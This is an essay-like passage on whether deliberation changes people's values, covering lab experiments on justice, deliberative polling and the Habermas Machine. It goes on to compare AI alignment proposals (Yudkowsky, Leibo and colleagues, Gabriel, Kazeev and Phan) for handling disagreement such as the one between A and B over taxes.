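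Chong's *Values Versus Interests in the Explanation of Social Conflict* discusses two views of how people come to hold their values. On the first, people absorb values from their families, schools and churches, and keep them long after conditions have changed. Scottish and Irish settlers in America, for example, were used to a shortage of wood and kept building small houses even when they had plenty of timber. On the second, people hold values that serve their interests, and behave differently when the rewards change. Chong thinks that interests matter more than most political scientists allow, but that they do not explain everything. If he is right, some people might keep their values despite many failed expectations, while others might change theirs after getting a new job.

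The theory of surprise is also hard to test because it does not specify how many surprises it takes to change someone's outlook. Unless researchers predict who will change their outlook and in which direction, a defender can always say that anyone who didn't change needed more surprises.

### Choosing a principle in the laboratory

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, created something like Rawls's veil of ignorance in the laboratory. Students in groups of five studied four principles for distributing income and discussed them for as long as they liked. Each group then had to agree on one, unanimously and by secret ballot. The experimenters used the chosen principle to select a distribution of incomes, gave each student a place in it at random, and paid the student in proportion to that income. If a group could not agree, the experimenters would pick a distribution at random,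 but all 81 groups agreed.

| Principle | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|
| Make the average income as high as possible, but let nobody fall below a set floor | 63 |
| Make the average income as high as possible | 10 |
| Make the average income as high as possible, but limit the gap between top and bottom | 7 |
| Make the lowest income as high as possible (the difference principle, applied to income) | 1 |

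Rawls predicted that people who did not know their own place in society would choose the difference principle, but these students almost never did. They wanted an income floor to protect the poorest and, beyond that, a higher average income. Polish researchers repeated the experiment with students who had grown up under communism, and most of those groups also chose a floor.

Discussion explains at most part of the agreement on a principle of justice, because many participants already held that principle. In a later American experiment with 470 people and the same four principles, 58 per cent had favoured their group's eventual choice before the discussion. The other 42 per cent accepted something other than their first choice, but they had a motive besides the arguments, because a group that failed to agree would have its pay decided by chance. The secret ballot protected people from open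 bullying, but they could still see that holding out might cost the whole group money.

The students also chose without knowing what they would earn, so they had a selfish reason to want a floor, just as people can buy fire insurance without having a view about justice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer partly met this objection by running a version in which students earned their money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the chosen principle taxed the best earners to pay for the floor. The students still accepted the floor after they were taxed. This result should interest A because the people who paid had worked for the money, although, unlike real taxpayers, they had agreed to the rule beforehand. The experiments are good evidence that people brought up in different societies can accept an income floor, which Hayek and Friedman also accepted, but they are not evidence that anyone's ultimate values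 changed.

### A weekend in Dallas

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event in September 2019 that brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. The participants read balanced briefings on 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13 with trained moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before the event and again just before going home. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

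Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and by the end their average ratings were closer on 22 of them. On the economic proposals, moving closer could mean quite different things.

| Average rating, before → after | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
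| Tax the wealth of the richest every year | 8.16 → 7.33 | 3.83 → 3.91 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.50 → 1.57 | 5.77 → 3.45 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 → 3.27 | 5.66 → 5.42 |

Democrats became less supportive of the minimum wage because they worried that one national figure ignored regional differences, and they turned against other proposals because of the national debt. A Democrat could have these concerns about means and costs and still want the poor to earn more just as much as before, so the ratings show a change in policy views and probably in factual beliefs. Support for the estate tax hardly changed, unlike in the online experiment. The question in Dallas already told people that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, so the discussion had less of a mistake to correct.

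The organisers tried to keep group pressure out. Nobody voted or raised a hand, the groups did not have to agree, and the final answers were confidential. People may still have wanted to please companions they had come to like. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In Stanford News (2021), Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, credits empathy, and the article reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room. Learning that is a reason to reconsider a policy, as it was for A when he saw children doing their homework in bed to keep warm. A wish to please the other side would have drawn the parties towards the middle, but on savings bonds and corporate tax both moved in the same direction. They may have been conforming to the general opinion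 in the room, but the arguments about cost are a simpler explanation.

Most of the changes faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On economic issues, the participants' average score rose from 4.26 to 4.79 over the weekend but was back down to 4.34 ten months later. On immigration, it fell from 4.34 to 3.17 and then rose back to 4.01. Compared with the control group, hardly any effect on policy views remained.

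Yet the participants seemed to vote differently. In October 2020, they preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group preferred him by only 4. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend had made people more politically engaged, since the participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. But the two groups had differed from the start. The participants included fewer Republicans and fewer people without any college education, and their views were somewhat more liberal. To allow for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues predicted each participant's vote from their original characteristics. They still found more support for Biden than predicted, mostly among people with fairly moderate views. So the weekend may have affected votes, but by much less than 24 points, and apparently without a lasting change in the policies people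 supported, let alone in their values.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading does not matter if the aim is to learn what the public thinks once it has heard the arguments. They have a point, because forgetting a proof does not refute it. But someone who has really come to value something new should not need a yearly briefing to keep valuing it. A weekend is also short compared with the decades over which freed slaves changed what other people meant by freedom.

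A later event came closest to producing a lasting change of values. Helena's *America in One Room*, a follow-up study by the organisation that runs these events, covers about 500 people who discussed elections online. Before the discussion, 75 per cent supported the goal of making sure that everyone who wants to vote can do so. Afterwards 92 per cent did, and three months later 85 per cent still did. This shift could reflect a change of values, since it concerns a goal rather than a policy, but many Republicans had also changed a factual belief. The share of Republicans who thought easier registration opens the way to fraud fell from 57 per cent to 41 per cent, and was 49 per cent three months later. Some of them may have valued voting all along and only stopped worrying that the goal would help people cheat.

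In June 2025, the organisers brought together 175 voters in Philadelphia. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides*, the announcement by the research centre involved, reports that support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 per cent as people considered the budget. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 per cent. The announcement compares people only with their own earlier answers and gives no figures for a control group. Still, people in Dallas also became less keen on expensive programmes and more welcoming to immigrants.

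### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for group discussion in which the participants never meet. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, the Habermas Machine, which is built from large language models (AI systems that generate text). People in the United Kingdom, in groups of about five, each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticized the winner in writing, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

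Over 5,700 people took part in the experiments. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a fellow participant trained and paid to mediate, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. Group members also moved closer together. On average, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, and in the first set of groups, the proportion in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. However, participants said that their own view had stayed the same in 60 per cent of the discussions and had moved towards the group's in 30 per cent.

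There is strong evidence against the idea that people converged merely because they learned what the majority thought. Majorities did grow more often than minorities, in about 30 per cent of discussions against 20 to 26 per cent. But Tessler and colleagues also had 75 groups read and rate one another's paragraphs without any group statement, and these groups did not converge at all, though their members could see where the others stood at least as plainly. Something in the statements seems to have made the difference, perhaps that they put each side's concerns into words the other side could accept. The revised statements did not just repeat the majority view, since they gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would justify (36 per cent, when minorities made up 29 per cent of the members).

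For a separate online assembly, the researchers recruited 200 people representative of the British population. After discussion, support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. No experts spoke and nobody supplied briefings, so any new facts or reasons came from other members. The questions were mostly about policy. The researchers measured opinions immediately before and after each session, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

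Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in the discussion paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people may speak more honestly to a machine because it will not judge them and they can remain anonymous. They also acknowledge that the system combines opinions without checking whether they are well informed. If all five members of a group mistakenly believe that the estate tax falls on ordinary families, the system may help them reach an agreement based on that belief.

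A more recent experiment separates private reflection from group discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that people who first reflected on an issue with an AI system changed their views more before meeting their group than people who prepared in other ways, but had changed no more overall by the end. Discussion brought the most extreme members of a group closer together under every form of preparation, and most of all after the AI-guided reflection. Group pressure cannot explain the changes people made before meeting their group, but the AI system might have steered them. The similar overall change suggests that it did not steer them much. The researchers do not assume that a change of opinion is an improvement.

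*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection from the critic Volpe that a system designed to maximise agreement may work against the kind of discussion Habermas had in mind, in which only the better reasons decide the outcome. The machine's designers trained it to find wording that people would approve of, and people approve for many reasons. If it offered A and B the statement that taxes should be fair and should not punish hard work, both could sincerely endorse it. But A would be thinking of the hours he spent in his shop and B of a cleaner with two jobs, and each could mistakenly believe that the other had been persuaded.

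## Whose values should a powerful AI system serve?

Vague wording about fair taxes does little harm in a discussion group, where A and B only have to approve a statement. But if a government lets an AI system draft its tax law, the system has to act on some view of what fairness requires. Researchers call the task of making AI systems pursue the right goals "alignment", and what the right goals are depends partly on whether anyone can settle disputes like the one between A and B. If better information and careful thought would lead the two men to agree, engineers could try to build a system that works out what they would agree on. If not, the engineers need some other way to decide, and A or B will probably have to give something up.

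### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, took the first approach. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for one of two boxes because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in the other one. Someone who knows this and hands him the empty box has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. He wanted a very powerful AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together.

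Smith and Parfit expected ideal reasoners to agree, and Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect at least partial agreement. One is that people often disagree because they have the facts wrong, have solved a problem badly, or are acting on impulses they would rather not have. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up.

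In Yudkowsky's proposal, the system should do less where people's wishes disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, because he did not want the system simply to count votes. It would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. It would leave options open where it could not predict what people would decide, and if their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky was unsure how many of these rules belonged in the starting design, because a system that always requires compromise is hard to improve. But he insisted that engineers must not force wishes to agree, and he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent.

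Suppose the system predicts that A and B, once better informed, would both want an income floor, but that A would still reject a top tax rate above 30 per cent and B would still want 50. It could support the floor and leave the rate alone. But that would favour whichever of them prefers the rate already in force, so it would not be neutral.

A would also have to give up any guarantee that his property is safe. Yudkowsky mentions the end of private property as a choice future people might make that would shock people today. He refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A self-described libertarian correspondent objected that the majority could then coerce people who only wanted to be left alone. Yudkowsky answered that fixing libertarian rules for everyone would also impose a choice on humanity. He said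 a collective process could later hand decisions to individuals, but a process that began with individuals could never become collective. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong.

B has no guarantee either. Yudkowsky said there was a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the system off but could not change the outcome.

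In his best argument for taking these risks, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He could not expect them to adopt his values, so he would advise them not to trust their own present values too far and to take everyone's wishes into account. He concluded that he should follow the same advice. A can likewise imagine B programming the AI. A would not want B to build the difference principle into it, which gives A a reason not to build in Nozick's theory. But A may still think that taking everyone's wishes into account already concedes too much, because he denies that his neighbours' wishes have any bearing on what he earned.

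### If people would go on disagreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, would rather plan for permanent disagreement. In *Societal and technological progress*, they argue that much thinking about alignment rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which gives the geometry of a flat plane. Replacing that axiom gives different but equally consistent geometries. Similarly, they think, researchers can drop the axiom of convergence and still have a workable theory of AI safety.

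One of their examples of lasting disagreement is fairness, which can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards in proportion to effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. B appeals to need and A to effort. On their view, what lets such people live together is not a shared idea of fairness but practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They propose four principles for designing AI systems that fit into these arrangements:

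- **Contextual grounding.** A system needs to know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant may be out of place on a technical support line.
- **Community customization.** Communities can shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
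- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions, so that no single authority makes them all.

A defender of Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he never assumed the axiom. His system acts where people's wishes agree, and he thought it quite unlikely that a single moral theory existed for everyone to find. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of his proposal allow for great uncertainty, but object that even these treat people's idealised wishes as more correct than the ones they express. They also argue that people cannot tell from the inside which of their moral rules other cultures share. If so, engineers looking for agreement would rely on their own culture's idea of what it means to know more or to be a better person. This is a serious objection to building such a system, even if Yudkowsky is right that some agreement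 exists.

Their evidence against convergence is weaker. They point out that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. This is a reason to doubt that people will agree soon, but the people studied are never fully informed or free from bias, so it doesn't show that ideal reasoners would also disagree.

The four principles work best where communities can follow different rules. A Catholic school and a trade union could each have an assistant that follows its own customs. But A and B live in the same country and need one tax law. Leibo and colleagues would leave the choice of that law to institutions such as legislatures. Both men would then have to stop hoping that the AI system will declare one of them right, and the loser would have to live under a law he thinks unjust.

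This is worst for people whom existing institutions treat badly. Leibo and colleagues list coercion, self-interest and inertia among the things that keep societies stable, and all three helped to preserve slavery in Jamaica. They deny that their view permits everything, since societies that protect pluralism also condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. They answer the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can rigorously study which ways of managing conflict work. That is true, but whether a method works depends on its aim. Leibo and colleagues aim to keep conflict from tearing society apart, and the slaves who revolted in Saint-Domingue had a more important aim, which was to be free.

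### Principles that A and B could accept as fair

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, hopes for more than peaceful coexistence but does not expect people to agree about morality as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues against trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth. Even if someone found it, they could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree.

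He also would not have AI simply follow people's preferences. People may have learned to want little because they have always had little, and well-informed people can still want to hurt others. He looks instead for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

One approach is to look for a worldwide overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. Rights against violence and interference have broad support but leave many decisions open. Rights to food, health care and education would give designers more guidance but have less support. If designers included only the rights with the broadest support, B would have to accept AI systems that don't treat need as a claim of justice. If they added the others, A would have to accept claims on other people's resources that he rejects.

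Another approach is to have people choose principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably under human control, and that they might oppose large gaps between the people who gain from it and those who lose. On a strong version of this idea, a system would count as aligned only once it benefited the world's worst-off people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for how an AI assistant would help the members of a group. People who did not know their own position in the group chose to have the assistant help the worst-off first more often than those who did. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had rarely put the worst-off first, but they could choose an income floor instead. A would again object that the veil hides how people came by their positions.

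The third way is to combine people's views by voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions at once. Gabriel nevertheless sees value in discussing and voting on a system's most basic rules, because people will then have actually endorsed them. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion, since people in the past accepted terrible injustices. That warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with searching for principles that most people already support.

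In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel came closer to B's side. He argued that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems that help run a society's main institutions, and that the designers of these systems must pay particular attention to the worst-off. A could say that this is no longer a principle for people who disagree about justice, because it gives B much of what he argued for.

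A later paper, Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), puts more weight on procedure. It criticises two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling find both goals too incomplete to guide a system in every situation, and think they give too little weight to the need to justify a system's actions to the people they affect. Suppose A's AI accountant finds a legal way to halve his taxes. It has been honest and has done what he wanted, but other people must now pay more or receive less. For Gabriel and Keeling, the right principles come from fair processes. A would have to let other people help decide what his assistant may do for him, and B would have to accept the result if the process allowed tax avoidance. A and B might still disagree about which process is fair, since A could want taxpayers to have a veto. But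 both already accept elections, so they are closer to agreeing on a procedure than on a theory of justice.

### A floor beneath everyone's values

In a June 2026 position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan object to giving existing opinion so much weight. They hold that values help societies to thrive or fail, and that we can judge values by these results. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They think such attitudes make sense where institutions are corrupt, but also keep those institutions corrupt, because nobody gains by being the only one to follow the rules. An AI system that helped everyone get jobs through connections would make this corruption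 harder to end. They find similar attitudes in richer countries. In Europe, 68 per cent of people agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

They therefore propose a minimum standard that no community may lower. A system should aim to solve the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. It may not lie to a patient, even to help him keep to his treatment. Beyond this minimum, systems can adapt to local language and manners, and to disagreements over values where no outside benchmark shows that one side is right. Whether to favour growth or conservation is one such disagreement, and the choice between a top tax rate of 30 and 50 per cent seems to be another.

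The AI system would not help A evade a tax that he regards as theft, or help B assist a hungry family that wants to forge a benefits claim. Both would also have to hear inconvenient facts. These minimum standards are fairly easy for them to accept because neither would have to give up his view of justice, but for the same reason the standards do not settle their dispute.

Kazeev and Phan consider the charge that the floor is itself a product of modern Western culture. They grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but answer that each part of the floor has a benchmark other than popular opinion. We can check a claim against reality, advice against its outcomes, a statement against what the speaker believes, and a legal system against how predictably it applies its rules. They say that values about gender roles have no such benchmark, so an AI system could only add up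 people's opinions of them.

This is a good answer for accuracy, but a goal isn't worth pursuing just because we can check whether it has been met. An inquisitor, for example, can check a sermon against scripture without asking what anyone prefers. Competence also depends on which outcomes people want. Kazeev and Phan admit that a school's results could mean its pupils' earnings, their independence or how well they get on with their fellow citizens, and they leave that choice to users. The same difficulty arises when they judge whole societies. They count prosperity, trust and happiness as signs of success, and most people would agree, but A and B would still weigh them differently.

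The floor may also be too low for its purpose. Kazeev and Phan expect it to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. Yet a state could write caste segregation into law, apply the law predictably and describe it honestly, and an AI system could help run it without breaking any of the four requirements. They also note that hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. They say a system may refuse lawful requests that are harmful, but then some further value has to explain the refusal. Kazeev and Phan do not demand obedience to every statute, but the only unjust laws they discuss are ones that force a system to lie or keep silent. They do not discuss laws that people may have a duty to break, such as the ban on helping fugitive slaves in the United States in the 1850s.

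They prefer their floor to Yudkowsky's proposal because people can test systems against it today. They also argue that almost any set of goals requires it as a means. Yudkowsky's system might conclude that a wiser humanity would approve of some well-meant lies, but the floor would still forbid them. A and B could both welcome this ban, since neither can rely on a system that might deceive him for his own good.

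### Showing people where they disagree

Even a good list of principles leaves some conflicts unresolved. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues, partly from Berlin's pluralism, that no fixed statement of values can by itself keep a powerful AI aligned. If liberty and equality have no single correct ranking, an engineer who writes a formula for weighing them has to invent one, and the system will apply it in situations nobody foresaw. This is a good reason not to rely on one formula for everything, but a list of principles can leave the weights open, and Berlin accepted a few absolute prohibitions.

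Somebody still has to apply the list of principles. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) cites recent findings on training data in which people or models judge which of two answers better fits a set of principles. In a substantial share of cases, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. For example, a system that has to respect property and also care for the poor cannot determine from those principles alone what to say when A asks how to vote on the tax. Razeghi concludes that many choices about values appear only in the answers a system gives in actual use, so inspectors who test it on other material can miss them. A and B could check this simply by asking the same question many times, each in his own words, and comparing the answers.

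One response is for the system to show the disagreement. For differences above their floor, Kazeev and Phan want a system to present the range of reasonable views, which other researchers call "Overton pluralism". The philosophers Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher argued in 2025 that developers often suppress disagreement without good reason, and that this can hide both mistakes and the views of marginalised groups. The Habermas Machine searches for a statement that a group will approve. A system that shows disagreement could instead tell A and B that they agree about the floor, disagree about whether high taxes close shops, and would still disagree about what people deserve even if they knew the answer. They would each give up the support of a powerful system, but would learn what they still have to argue for.

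Two leading developers have adopted something similar. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political topics, but should say plainly what the evidence clearly shows. Where moral traditions conflict, Claude should lean towards cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also favours describing the main views fairly, but does not treat the wrongness of slavery as an open question. Both companies therefore combine fixed limits with neutrality on questions like A and B's, and each decides for itself which questions to treat neutrally.

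Critics doubt that this gives them enough authority. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgments from large numbers of people, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written list of principles. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), none of the three sufficiently justifies a system's morally controversial answers or makes them politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree. The criticism has less force against a system that only explains the arguments for tax rates of 30 and 50 per cent, because A and B can still decide for themselves. A system that sets the tax rate has to pick a number, and if it picks 50, A can question its right to do so.
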